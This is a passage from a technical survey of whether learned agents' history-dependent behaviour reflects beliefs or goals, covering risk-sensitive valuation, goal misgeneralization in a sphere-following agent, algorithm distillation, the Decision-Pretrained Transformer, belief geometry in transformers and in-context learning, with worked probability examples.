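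This match is one instance of a general result. A standard cautious valuation of an uncertain payoff X, with true probabilities P, is −(1/γ) log E[e^(−γX)]. For small γ it is roughly the average minus γ/2 times the variance. *Dynamic Programming* (2024) gives an equation that rewrites it in terms of pessimism:

−(1/γ) log E[e^(−γX)] = min over Q of { average of X under Q + (1/γ) × KL(Q, P) }

KL(Q, P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from the true probabilities P. A cautious player who knows the odds therefore values the gamble as if an opponent chose the odds but incurred a penalty for distorting them. The opponent does best by weighting each outcome by e^(−γX), as in the altered training. With γ = 0.5, the opponent lowers the chance of winning the fair gamble to 0.27, which makes the average −0.46. Adding the penalty of 0.22 gives the gamble a value of −0.24.

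Grau-Moya and colleagues acknowledge that their agents don't learn exactly this value. The agents learn the −0.46 without the added 0.22, so they are more cautious than the standard formula with the same coefficient. For example, they would accept a certain loss of 0.3 to avoid the gamble, while the formula would favor the gamble.

The introduction *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes the link between aversion to risk and protection against a wrong model as well known. The link also makes behavior hard to interpret outside machine learning. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz cite a 2010 model of household saving by Luo and Young, in which it is impossible to tell from data on consumption and savings whether a household is sensitive to risk, worried that its model is wrong, or impatient.

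### Evidence that would separate them

An experimenter could also give the network an extra output that learns to predict the next marble during training. After the altered training, this output should predict a win from the fair gamble with a probability of about 0.27. An agent trained on ordinary draws with a risk-averse objective should predict 0.5 and still decline the gamble. The prediction alone would be weak evidence, because the part of the network that chooses might not use it.

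A better experiment would test whether evidence changes the agent's choice. Suppose training includes equal numbers of honest worlds, with β = 0, and hostile ones, with β = −0.5. A pessimist who doesn't know which kind of world it is in values the fair gamble at −0.23, so it prefers a certain loss of 0.1. It then sees 20 draws, 10 of them wins. This record is 11 times as likely in an honest world as in a hostile one, so the pessimist should now be 92% sure that its world is honest. That raises the gamble's value to −0.04, so the pessimist should take it. A cautious player who already knew the odds learns nothing from the draws and still prefers the certain loss.

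Swapping the winning and losing colours would be less useful. It would identify an agent that believed green marbles were rare. But an agent that expects the odds to shift against whichever colour wins should decline the bet both before and after the swap, just as a risk-averse agent would.

Grau-Moya and colleagues gave each agent a single value of β, so an agent with β = −0.5 never trained in an honest world. Its prior excludes such a world, and no number of honest draws should change a belief that follows from that prior. Training rewarded the agents only for their average return in the altered world, which favours the belief explanation. But a belief that evidence cannot change has nearly the same effect as a fixed attitude to risk. When the contents of the urns are visible, a network can also learn to map the marbles to a value without representing any probability.

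Training on a mixture of worlds could also make an agent's willingness to gamble depend on its recent wins and losses. Grau-Moya and colleagues ask whether winning the lottery several times would make someone more willing to gamble, and they suggest studying risk attitudes that adapt to experience in future work. Suppose half the training worlds have β = 0.5 and half have β = −0.5. After one win on the fair gamble, the agent should assign a 73% probability to β = 0.5, which gives another gamble an expected return of 0.21. After one loss, the expected return is −0.21. The agent should therefore gamble after a win and stop after a loss, even though it maximizes only its average return.

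### Goals about the total

An agent may also take risks because of what it has already earned. Suppose two players each need a total of at least 10 points and have one pull left. Both know that lever A gives 2 points for certain, while lever B gives 6 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing. One player has 8 points and the other has 5, only because of a coin toss at the start that had nothing to do with the levers.

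| Points so far | Chance of reaching 10 with A | Chance of reaching 10 with B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 |

The player with 8 points should pull A and the player with 5 should pull B, even though they have the same belief about the levers and the same number of pulls left. One lever is clearly better for each of them, so even perfect play toward this goal fails the same-belief test. The revealed-state test makes no difference because nothing is hidden. A player who wanted the highest average return would pull A in every row, since 2 is more than 0.3 × 6 = 1.8.

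With two pulls left, a single point can change the best plan. A player with 6 points is certain to reach 10 by pulling A twice. With 5 points, the best plan is to pull B and, if it pays nothing, pull B again. This reaches 10 with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51, whereas starting with A gives a probability of only 0.3.

Risk aversion doesn't always create this need to remember. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) examines which goals a planner can optimise by working backwards from the end of a task without adding anything to the state. Without discounting, such a goal must have a *translation property*, meaning that adding the same amount to the outcomes of two options never reverses the preference between them. The planner can then ignore everything the agent has already earned. Among goals that vary continuously with the distribution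 of returns, only the average and the exponential valuations qualify. A threshold goal is not continuous in this sense, but it also lacks the translation property, because 3 extra points reverse the choice between A and B.

The valuation from the altered training does have the property. Adding c to every V multiplies each weight by the same factor, e^(βc), which cancels when Z rescales the probabilities. The probabilities therefore stay the same, and every option's value rises by c. An agent with this valuation can be very cautious and still have no reason to keep track of its winnings.

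Discounting complicates this because later payoffs count for less, so their variability also matters less. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz describe a player with an exponential valuation who chooses repeatedly between two gambles. One pays 0 or 4 with equal probability, and the other pays 1 with probability 0.9 and 5 with probability 0.1. The player should take the safer second gamble at the first choice and the riskier one at every later choice, whatever it has won, so it needs to track time but not its earnings.

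For goals such as thresholds, researchers add the accumulated reward to the state, much as a reward machine adds a record of events. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) traces the idea back to at least 1977. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, call the added variable *stock*. After each reward r, the stock c becomes

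c′ = (c + r) / γ

where γ is now the discount factor. Dividing by γ keeps past rewards on the same scale as future ones, which the agent measures from the present step. Without discounting, a starting stock of −10 makes the stock equal to the points earned so far minus the target. It is −2 for the player with 8 points and −5 for the player with 5, and each needs future rewards to bring it up to at least 0.

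The same approach works for improving the average of an agent's worst outcomes, such as the worst 10%. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (2023) describes the added variable as the remaining budget. This variable and the visible state together are a sufficient statistic of the history.

Ávila Pires and colleagues also trained a network to use stock in the video game Pong. They could make the agent finish with different scores that they chose by changing its starting stock. The game's rules and the network's weights stayed the same, so the agent had to adjust its play according to how its points so far compared with the target.

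An agent that learned its goal from reward could still behave this way because it is inferring how generous the levers are. If high scores in training usually came from generous levers, a high score is evidence that the current levers are generous. A gift of points can distinguish this from playing to reach a target, provided the agent has learned that gifts are random. Three extra points should make a player with 5 points and a target of 10 switch from B to A, but they should not change the choice of an agent that uses its score only to judge the levers.

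## An agent that keeps following a bad guide

An agent trained only in hostile worlds, like some of those in the urn experiments, may hold a belief that no run of fair draws can change. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a navigation agent that may have the same problem. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that used a wrong order, the agent followed it too and kept losing points.

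### The task and the agent

Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022) describe the agent they built in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*. The agent moves around a simulated landscape with obstacles and several large spheres. At the start of each episode, the program picks a random circular order for the spheres and keeps it hidden. The first sphere the agent enters always earns 1 point. After that, the agent gains 1 point for each correct next sphere and loses 1 for each wrong one. After a mistake, it must start the circle again from the wrong sphere it entered. It may follow the order in either direction. With five spheres there are 12 possible orders, so a random guess at the whole order has a 1 in 12 chance of being right.

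A scripted partner visits the spheres in the correct order. In training, it vanished and reappeared at random during each episode, so the agent did best by following the partner while it was there and remembering the route for when it was not.

The agent uses simulated laser rays to detect the type and distance of the nearest object and the colour of any sphere. It also receives its reward from the previous step, so it can tell at once that it has entered a wrong sphere. It never sees the correct order or the partner's score. These inputs go into an LSTM with 512 units, whose output the policy uses to choose movements. The agent got no reward just for following its partner. During training, the network also had to predict where the partner was, and agents trained without this extra task ignored the partner and never learned to score.

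### What the agent did

Shah and colleagues tested the agent in worlds 32 metres across with obstacles and five spheres, using 100 random seeds for each kind of partner. The partner now stayed for the whole episode. According to the accompanying website, *Goal Misgeneralization*, the agent did about as well as the expert when it had one to follow. With an "anti-expert", which always goes to an incorrect next sphere, it did far worse than a policy that moves at random. It would also have scored higher by doing nothing, since acting randomly and doing nothing both usually earn 0 or 1 in this game.

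Bhoopchand and colleagues had already noticed the problem and recorded several variants of it. In one, the partner took the correct order for 900 steps, half the episode, and then switched to a wrong one. The agent kept following, although it had just spent 900 steps earning points on the correct order. It could probably have continued alone, because in another episode the partner vanished at the halfway point and the agent stayed on the correct route. In another variant, the partner took a wrong order from the start and then vanished, and the agent repeated the wrong route by itself. These are plots of single episodes, so we can't tell from them how often the agent behaves this way.

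### Copying, trusting or following a rule

Shah and colleagues list the agent's learned goal as "imitate demonstration". They consider a network's behaviour consistent with a goal if the network performs the corresponding task well in that setting, whether or not it represents the goal or has any desire to pursue it. Their label therefore leaves open why the agent follows the guide.

Perhaps the agent's goal is to copy its partner. The goal would have to be something like "visit the spheres in the order the partner did", because a goal of merely staying near the partner can't fully explain why the agent keeps visiting spheres after the partner has gone. Such a goal depends on history in the same way as the goal of obeying signs in Bakker's T-maze.

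The agent may instead want points and believe that its partner knows the order. This would also explain why it repeats a wrong route when it is alone, because it would believe the route is correct.

The agent may also have learned a rule that fits neither description well, such as "go where the partner goes, and if there is no partner, repeat the last route". In training, following was the best thing to do whenever the partner was present, so using its rewards at those times would have helped the network little. Bhoopchand and colleagues found a unit in the agent's memory that is active whenever the agent is inside a sphere, whatever reward it gets there, and others that indicate whether the partner is present. Such a rule would need roughly this information. But the network has 512 units, and some of the others may well encode the reward.

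In 1,000 trials, the agent always went round the circle in the direction its partner had shown, although the opposite direction earns the same points. This is weaker evidence than it might seem, because an agent that only maximizes points could go in either direction without losing any.

### A prior of zero

The belief explanation can account for why the agent keeps following a bad guide. Bhoopchand and colleagues point out that the agent had met only near-perfect experts in training. If training makes a network behave like an ideal learner whose prior is the distribution of training tasks, the network will assign zero probability to a guide being bad.

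Suppose that an agent following a good guide gets a penalty at 5% of spheres, because it sometimes brushes against the wrong one on the way, and that an agent following a bad guide gets one at 95%. These figures are only for illustration. By Bayes' rule,

P(bad | penalty) = 0.95 × P(bad) / [0.95 × P(bad) + 0.05 × P(good)]

If P(bad) is 0, the numerator in Bayes' rule is 0, so the posterior probability that the guide is bad stays at 0 however many penalties the learner receives. The learner attributes every penalty to bad luck. With any other prior, each penalty multiplies the odds that the guide is bad by 0.95/0.05, or 19.

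| Prior probability of a bad guide | After 1 penalty | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00002 | 0.0004 | 0.007 | 0.12 | 0.71 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.996 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.999 | >0.999 |

Following is worth 0.9 points per sphere with a good guide and −0.9 with a bad one. Suppose the learner can instead avoid the spheres and earn nothing, and starts with a prior of 1 in 100 that the guide is bad. If it considers only the next sphere, it should stop following after the second penalty. With 20 spheres still to come, it should try once more, because a point there would make a good guide likely again, and the learner could then keep earning points by following for the rest of the episode. After a third penalty it should give up. Even a prior of one in a million delays the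 loss of trust by only a few spheres, whereas a learner with a prior of zero would never lose trust.

### Why certainty about the guide is not enough

That calculation treats the guide's quality as the only unknown, but the order of the spheres is also unknown, and rewards are direct evidence about it. Call the spheres A to E, and suppose the guide leads the agent from A to C and then to E, with a penalty each time. C can't be next to A or E in the correct circle, so its neighbours must be B and D. Only two of the 12 possible circles remain, B-C-D-A-E and B-C-D-E-A. A and E are neighbours in both, so the agent can earn a point by going from E to A, whatever it believes about the guide. After that, it needs at most one wrong guess to work out the full order.

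An ideal learner that was certain its guide was good, but allowed for occasional mistakes, would therefore follow it into a few wrong spheres and then stop, because it would know the order. It shouldn't abandon an order that has earned it points for half an episode. So a prior of zero on the guide being bad could explain why the agent follows it at first, but not why it continues to.

The other possibility is that good guides in training never made a wrong move that the agent could see. Then the agent has learned two rules without exception, that the partner's next sphere is correct and that a penalty marks an incorrect one. If the agent follows the partner correctly and is still penalised, one of these rules must be wrong. This event had probability zero under the prior, so Bayes' rule gives 0 divided by 0 and the posterior is undefined. What the agent does next depends on how its network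 generalises, and it may or may not keep following the partner.

All this weakens the claim that the agent is reasoning correctly from a bad prior. Its weights could still encode a cruder trust in partners, without an ideal learner's ability to deduce the order.

### Could the agent have done better?

The agent may have kept following a bad guide because it didn't know how to find the correct order of the spheres itself. In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) describe training an agent in a small, empty world with four spheres. The agent first learned to follow its partner, then to remember the route, and finally to work out the order by trial and error without a partner. In harder worlds, the researchers deliberately prevented this last stage by raising the difficulty as the agent improved, so that learning from the partner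 stayed worthwhile. The agent in the bad-guide tests came from this harder training and couldn't solve the task alone.

Shah and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization only when a network has the abilities that the intended goal requires. They provisionally define this as being able to learn the task quickly with a little tuning. Their evidence in this case is that the agent navigates well and receives its rewards, which is weaker evidence than a tuning experiment would provide.

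Lack of skill can't explain why the agent kept entering spheres. Networks that Bhoopchand and colleagues trained without a partner learned to avoid the spheres altogether, so avoiding losses is easy enough to learn. The agent from the small world would make a better test subject, because it has learned to use its rewards to find the order. If it still kept following a bad guide, lack of skill would be a poor explanation.

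### Training with a few bad guides

The obvious experiment is to train new agents with a small share of bad guides. Bhoopchand and colleagues proposed something similar, using a mixture of experts that includes noisy ones and ones with different objectives. They expected the agent to learn whom to copy and when to explore for itself.

If agents trained with bad guides stopped following them, that wouldn't show why the original agent followed them. This training makes copying a poor way to get reward and also gives the agent reason to doubt its guide, so it could change the agent's goal just as easily as its belief.

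A simpler game shows that variety in training can change what an agent pursues. In CoinRun, the agent runs through a level to reach a coin, normally at the far right. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reported that agents trained with the coin there fail when it is elsewhere. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten LSTM-based networks per condition, testing each on 1,000 episodes. Networks trained with the coin at the end usually ran past a coin in the middle. They scored almost the same when the coin was invisible, so they evidently weren't steering towards it. Networks trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level collected it wherever it was. Since the coin is normally visible in this game, a mistaken belief about a hidden fact probably doesn't explain the original failure.

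It is therefore more informative to measure when the agent stops following the guide than whether it stops. An agent that tracks beliefs should stop sooner if bad guides were more common in training, as in the table, or if accidental penalties are rare in its world. It should also take the guide's earlier successes into account. With the figures above, each correct sphere divides the odds of a bad guide by 19, so each early success should cancel one later penalty. An agent that had learned a rule such as "leave after two penalties" would not show this cancellation. This comparison needs only one trained network, though it would work best with many spheres, because the agent then takes longer to deduce the order from its own rewards.

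If very few guides in training are bad, an agent may keep following a bad one because it had little incentive to learn to stop. An expert scores about 23 points per episode in a flat, five-sphere world. At the same pace, an agent that followed a bad guide throughout would finish at about −21, while one that stopped after two penalties would finish at −1. If 1% of guides are bad, learning to stop adds only 0.2 points per episode on average, less than 1% of the expert's score. Training might never teach the agent to stop, even though an ideal learner with the same experience would do so within a few spheres. Researchers would need to try larger shares of bad guides before concluding that an agent values copying.

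Tests should measure how closely the agent follows the guide as well as its score. Together, the two measures distinguish an agent that scores low because it follows a bad guide from one that scores low without following the guide. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) includes a similar check. It trained policies on different mixtures of levels, some of which distinguish the true goal from a proxy, and scored them on both goals, although training never used the proxy. In two tasks, "cheese in the corner" and "cheese on a dish", every training method did well on levels where the goals agree. On levels where they differ, the proxy scores suggested that policies failing at the true goal still pursued the proxy competently.

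An experiment could separate belief from goal more cleanly if the agent learned about bad guides without ever losing points by following one. The experimenter could give reliable and unreliable partners different colours and put the agent behind a barrier, where it can only watch and must predict whether each partner's next sphere will be correct. Once the barrier is removed, an agent that follows because it believes its partner is reliable should ignore an unreliable one from the first sphere. If the agent predicts that the partner's next sphere will be wrong but follows anyway, copying may itself be its goal, or it may not use the prediction when choosing how to move.

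## Transformers that adapt from context in decision tasks

The navigation agent learned from a partner moving around in the same world, while other agents learn from records of earlier learners. An agent can learn from these records when to change its behavior as well as what to do, so the way it responds to its own past may be copied from the earlier learners.

Many of these agents are transformers, which can reread their context before each action. Unlike a recurrent network, a transformer therefore does not need to form a compact summary that treats "win, loss" and "loss, win" alike. It receives the two sequences as different inputs, and passes the same-belief test only if it has learned to compute the same answer from both.

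### Imitating a learner

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on many separate tasks and saved its full history on each, from early attempts to competent play. They then trained a transformer to predict each action in these histories from the steps before it. The transformer was never trained on reward directly. It improved by trial and error on new tasks, starting with an empty context and keeping its weights fixed.

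The transformer needed a context of two to four episodes to learn a nearly optimal method. A transformer trained the same way but only on expert play failed to explore in most of the tasks, presumably because records of expert play contain no examples of improvement.

Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, derive what a perfectly trained imitator does after a context x:

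π(a | x) = Σ_M P(M | x) × P(a | x, M)

P(M | x) is the probability of task M given the context x, and P(a | x, M) is the probability that the source algorithm takes action a in that task after x. Ma and colleagues conclude that the imitator infers the task and then acts as the source would. But they define the source as a rule that chooses actions from the context alone, so P(a | x, M) is the same for every M. Because the task probabilities add up to 1, the imitator simply copies the source's response to x. Inferring the task becomes useful when the imitator is given only part of the source's history, because the task then helps predict what the source had learned from the rest.

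Copying can produce order effects that no belief about the levers would justify. Suppose that in half of all tasks lever A wins with probability 0.8 and lever B with probability 0.2, and in the other half the rates are swapped. The source pulls A with probability p, which starts at 0.5. A win on A moves p a tenth of the way to 1, and a loss moves it a tenth of the way to 0. After six wins and four losses on A, an ideal learner is 94% sure that A is the better lever, whatever the order. The source's p is 0.48 if the wins came first and 0.64 if they came last. A perfect imitator would have the same two probabilities and would fail the same-belief test. It would do so only because its source learns slowly, though an observer might think that it expects the levers to change or likes to finish on a win.

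Real reinforcement learning algorithms are slow in a similar way. Son, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning*, point out that these algorithms change their policies gradually, and some deliberately prevent abrupt changes, so they keep repeating poor actions after finding something better. Transformers trained to imitate them do the same. Son and colleagues therefore train the transformer to predict observations and rewards as well, then let it simulate several courses of action and take the first step of the best one. The environment's responses don't depend on how slowly the source algorithm learned, so these predictions don't inherit the delay. The planning version did better than plain imitation and needed fewer interactions with the environment.

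Laskin and colleagues trained a transformer on only every tenth episode of a source algorithm's learning history, and it learned faster than the source had. The tasks were the same, so the speed at which the transformer responded to evidence came from the training histories.

Imitating an algorithm can also help when the test differs from training. In a bandit with ten levers, the odd-numbered levers were more rewarding 95% of the time in training, and the even-numbered levers were more rewarding 95% of the time in the test. The imitator was trained to copy the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, which adds a bonus to the estimated reward of levers it has rarely tried. On the reversed task, the imitator did nearly as well as UCB and better than RL² agents trained on reward. An ideal learner with the training prior would start with the odd levers. UCB has no such prior, and the imitator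 may have learned to start without favoring either group.

### Predicting the best action

*Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) divides this kind of training into three components: a distribution of tasks, an algorithm that gathers the context, and an expert that supplies the actions to predict. In the *Decision-Pretrained Transformer* (DPT), the expert is given the task's identity.

In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained the DPT on bandits with five levers. Each lever's average reward was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and individual rewards varied around that average with a standard deviation of 0.3. For each bandit, the researchers recorded up to 500 pulls, chosen largely at random, and trained the transformer to identify the best lever, which they knew because they had created the bandit.

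In the example with two levers, suppose the context contains a single pull, a win on A. A is the better lever in about four fifths of the training examples with this context, so the transformer learns to give A a probability of 0.8. If it then chooses a lever at random with these probabilities, it is doing *posterior sampling*, which means drawing one task from the belief state and taking the best action for that task. In bandits, this is the Thompson sampling that Ortega and colleagues derived for agents that imitate informed experts.

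Both levers are equally informative about the task here, so the best player always pulls A after the win and wins the next pull 68% of the time. A posterior sampler chooses at random, pulling B one time in five, which lowers its win rate to 61%. It pulls B because it samples from its posterior, not because it prefers variety or because of anything that happened on B, and these pulls become rarer as evidence accumulates.

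When the DPT had to choose from a fixed record, Lee and colleagues made it take the action with the highest predicted probability. This rule has a different weakness, because the labels don't show how much better the best lever is. Suppose lever A pays 0.5 on average, and lever B pays 0.6 in 60% of tasks and nothing in the rest. B is more likely to be the best lever, but it pays only 0.36 on average. A perfectly trained DPT with one pull left would choose B and earn less on average than if it had chosen A.

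Lee and colleagues proved that the DPT's behaviour has exactly the same distribution as posterior sampling, with the training tasks as the prior, under several assumptions:

- The network reproduces the training distribution exactly, for every context, and training covers every context that matters.
- Whoever gathered the context chose each action using only what had been observed so far, with no private knowledge of the task. The paper calls such data *compliant*.
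- In tasks with several steps, the network also receives the states it has visited in the current episode and the actions it took there, and it trains on matching examples.

The last assumption keeps the agent committed to one sampled task. Without it, an agent unsure which of two corners holds the goal could draw a new guess at every step and go back and forth between them. The DPT in the experiments lacked this extra input, an omission Lee and colleagues call a convenient approximation.

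In the bandit tests, the DPT matched Thompson sampling, whether it chose using a fixed record or gathered its own data. It also handled noise levels that weren't in its training data.

### Why the training target matters

Lee and colleagues also trained a DPT on bandits in which the levers' rewards were related, so that pulling one lever gave evidence about others. The contexts came from a version of Thompson sampling that ignored this relation. The DPT learned to use the relation, and nearly matched an algorithm that had been given it in advance. A model trained to imitate the actions in those contexts would probably have improved little on the method that produced them. The DPT could do better because it was trained on correct labels instead.

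The difference also appeared in a 10×10 dark room with a hidden goal. Given a record of random wandering that had earned 1.1 points on average, the DPT earned 61.5. A transformer trained by Algorithm Distillation did worse when given random records. Lee and colleagues explain that this transformer had learned to infer a policy better than the one in its context, but not necessarily the best one.

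Correct labels don't remove the demonstrator's influence if the demonstrator has private knowledge. Suppose two levers are equally likely to be the better one, and the better lever loses 20% of the time while the other loses 80%. A demonstrator who knows which is better pulls it nine times in ten, and the record contains one pull of A, which loses. If A is better, this happens with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. If B is better, it happens with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The network should therefore be 69% sure that A is better, even though it lost. If the demonstrator had chosen at random, the network should be only 20% sure.

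Lee and colleagues saw something like this when they mixed expert data into the training contexts. The resulting network behaved much like a cautious rule that avoids levers with few recorded pulls. In training, a lever's popularity was evidence that it was good, so this behavior need not reflect risk aversion or loyalty to familiar levers. The same response becomes a mistake when the network gathers its own data, because its own choice of A is not evidence about which lever is better.

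### Belief geometry in sequence predictors

The experiments so far compare behaviour, but Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for beliefs inside transformers trained only to predict the next symbol in a sequence. The sequences came from hidden Markov processes, in which a hidden state changes at random and each symbol gives a clue to it. There are no actions, so an ideal observer updates its belief about the hidden state from the symbols alone.

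One process, Mess3, has three states and three symbols. At each step the state stays the same with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves to one of the other two. The symbol then matches the state with probability 0.85. The ideal observer gives state B a probability of 0.59 after "A, B" but only 0.36 after "B, A", so correct beliefs depend on the order of the symbols. The ideal beliefs form a fractal when plotted in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about each state. This pattern is unlikely to appear in a network by accident.

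The transformer had four layers and read up to ten symbols. Shai and colleagues fed it every possible sequence and recorded its *residual stream*, the list of 64 numbers per position that each layer reads and adds to. They then used linear regression to find the matrix W and offset c that brought Wa + c closest to the ideal belief, where a is the recorded activity. The fitted points formed the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and it also appeared when they fitted the regression to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle.

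The second process generates bits in groups of three. The first two are random, and the third is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An observer who knows that a new group is about to start and one who has just seen its first bit both expect a fair coin toss next. After that toss, the second observer can work out the following bit, while the first still expects a coin toss. The ideal observer has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-bit forecast. The network kept these states distinct, although training on the next bit would seem to allow merging them. Distances between its representations matched distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-bit forecasts.

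For this process, the beliefs could be read only from all the layers together, not from the last one alone. A distinction that doesn't affect the next output can be gone by the last layer, even though earlier layers still hold it and the network needs it for later predictions.

Shai and colleagues didn't test whether the network updates these beliefs by anything like Bayes' rule. They mention a hand-built transformer that predicts the three-bit process perfectly without storing beliefs in this linear form, so good prediction doesn't require that form. As with the recurrent networks, decoding a belief doesn't establish that the network uses it.

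### How attention changes the update

Bayes' rule works through a sequence one symbol at a time, and each new belief depends on the last. Attention, the part of a transformer that gathers information from earlier positions, handles them in parallel. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, studied how a transformer with a single layer copes with this on Mess3. They propose that attention calculates

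P(s) + Σ [P(s | one past symbol) − P(s)]

where P(s) is the probability of state s before any symbols arrive. The sum runs over the past symbols, each taken as if it were the only one.

In one of their settings, the state stays the same with probability 0.7 and the symbol matches it with probability 0.6. A symbol's contribution then shrinks to 0.55 of its size with each further step. The formula gives these values:

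| Symbols seen, oldest first | Correct probability of state A | Sum of separate contributions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| A, B | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| A, A | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| A, A, A | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| a long run of A | 0.82 | 0.93 |

The sum gives too high a confidence after a run of A's because it counts each A in full, even though the earlier ones made the later ones likely.

The trained network followed this scheme closely. Its attention to past symbols faded at the predicted rate and depended little on which symbols they were. After attention, the network's activations formed the fractal that the formula predicts, which differs from the fractal of ideal beliefs. The next part of the network, which processes each position separately, transformed this fractal into one close to that of ideal beliefs.

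The theory also predicts that networks with one attention unit, or head, will fail when the state usually changes at each step. In that case, an A one step ago is evidence against A now, and an A two steps ago is evidence for it. The contributions therefore alternate in sign, but attention weights can't be negative. Networks with one head did predict poorly in such cases, and a second head solved the problem by supplying the negative contributions.

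Piotrowski and colleagues note that deeper networks may well work differently, and their formula fits less well when symbols are very informative. But the result suggests that history dependence could also arise as a by-product of how attention combines evidence. If the later correction were imperfect, a long run of one symbol would influence the network too much.

The networks in both studies make predictions but do not take actions. They can show how a transformer might hold a belief, but not what an agent would use it for.

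### Histories longer than those in training

A transformer can attend only to what is still in its context. Ma and colleagues tested what happens when that context is interrupted. Their source algorithm, UCB, pulled levers 50 times. The researchers then inserted a delay of random actions with zero reward, followed by 50 more pulls on the same levers. Real rewards were noisy and almost never exactly zero, so a run of zeros marked the interruption.

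An imitator with a short context could no longer access the first 50 pulls and had to explore again. One with a long context did well at the training delay of 50 steps but much worse at delays of 100 and 200. An ideal learner would ignore the extra zeros, so having the evidence in context isn't enough if the network hasn't learned to use contexts of that length.

Ma and colleagues' own design brings back a recurrent memory. When the context fills up, a second transformer compresses it into a fixed number of stored vectors, and a learned gate blends these with the earlier vectors. This version matched UCB at all the delays. Having to compress the context may have taught it to drop the zeros. Zhao, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Transformer Context Compression for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, show how small such a summary can be when it only has to estimate the returns of a fixed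 policy. On one sampled task, a context accurate to 0.01 was 88.7% smaller than the sufficient statistics of the standard algorithm.

*Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) tested transformers on 100 MDPs that were not in the training set. The transformer stayed close to its teacher, a standard learning algorithm that it was trained to imitate, over long histories, and both approached the exact optimal policy for each MDP. The optimal policy is computed with the MDP already known, so part of the early gap is unavoidable for an agent that has to learn the task. The close match with the teacher is more informative because it suggests that the transformer had learned the teacher's way of using history and could apply it to new tasks.

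### A same-belief test for the DPT

A network can match Thompson sampling in reward without responding to its history as Thompson sampling does. Chen, Du and colleagues checked for this in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026), using what amounts to a same-belief test. They took 5,000 contexts from different bandits and changed each one without changing what an ideal learner should believe. One change sorted the pulls from lowest reward to highest. The other replaced each lever's rewards with new ones that had the same total. They tested whether the network's action probabilities had shifted on average.

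The DPT failed every test, in three kinds of bandit and with contexts of 25 to 500 pulls. Chen and colleagues then built a version that could not detect order. It passed the sorting test automatically but still failed when they replaced the rewards, so sensitivity to order explained only part of the failure.

With 5,000 contexts, such a test can detect a very small shift, and the p-values are a poor guide to its size. Training would also almost never include 500 pulls sorted by reward, so the network's response to these altered contexts depends on how it generalises. Random shuffles would be more natural, but if the original pulls were random too, a shuffled context is as likely as the original and the average shift is zero by symmetry. An experimenter could instead measure the typical size of the change after a shuffle, in cases where one lever is clearly best.

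A second test used the fact that an ideal learner can't expect its belief to move in a particular direction. After a win on A in the two-lever example, the probability that A is better is 0.8. Another pull of A raises this to 0.94 with probability 0.68 and lowers it to 0.5 with probability 0.32, so the average is still 0.8. Chen and colleagues had networks simulate future pulls and rewards, then checked whether the networks' action probabilities stayed the same on average.

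They used two new variants of the DPT because the original doesn't predict rewards. The first, DPT′, predicts the best action and its reward, and it failed every time. This failure is weak evidence, because DPT′ learns about each lever's rewards only from tasks where that lever is best. The rewards it predicts will therefore tend to be too high, so even a perfectly trained DPT′ could fail.

The second variant, GDPT, avoids this problem. It learns to continue records made by an expert learner such as Thompson sampling, including the ordinary rewards. It failed all but two tests of imagined futures, and every test with sorted or replaced rewards. Yet in bandits with Gaussian rewards, it lost only slightly more reward than Thompson sampling. In these bandits, Thompson sampling depends only on how often each lever was pulled and its total reward, so a perfect copy of it would pass the tests.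 Neither the demonstrator nor any reward for particular sequences can explain GDPT's failures. The most likely cause is that the network learned an approximation that is good enough for the histories it usually receives.

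## Language models in coin-flip tests and long tasks

Developers train a language model mainly to predict the next word in human-written text. The model can also learn a new task from a few worked examples in its context, without changing its weights. This is called *in-context learning*. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that the model does this by inferring what kind of document it is reading.

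Their example is a prompt that reads "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". Many continuations would be true, including "a physicist", but GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. On their account, a hidden concept, such as the usual order of facts in a short biography, shapes each training document. To predict the text well, the model has to work out the concept from what it has read so far:

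p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

The sum runs over all possible concepts. This is the argument about meta-trained bandit players again, with documents in place of games.

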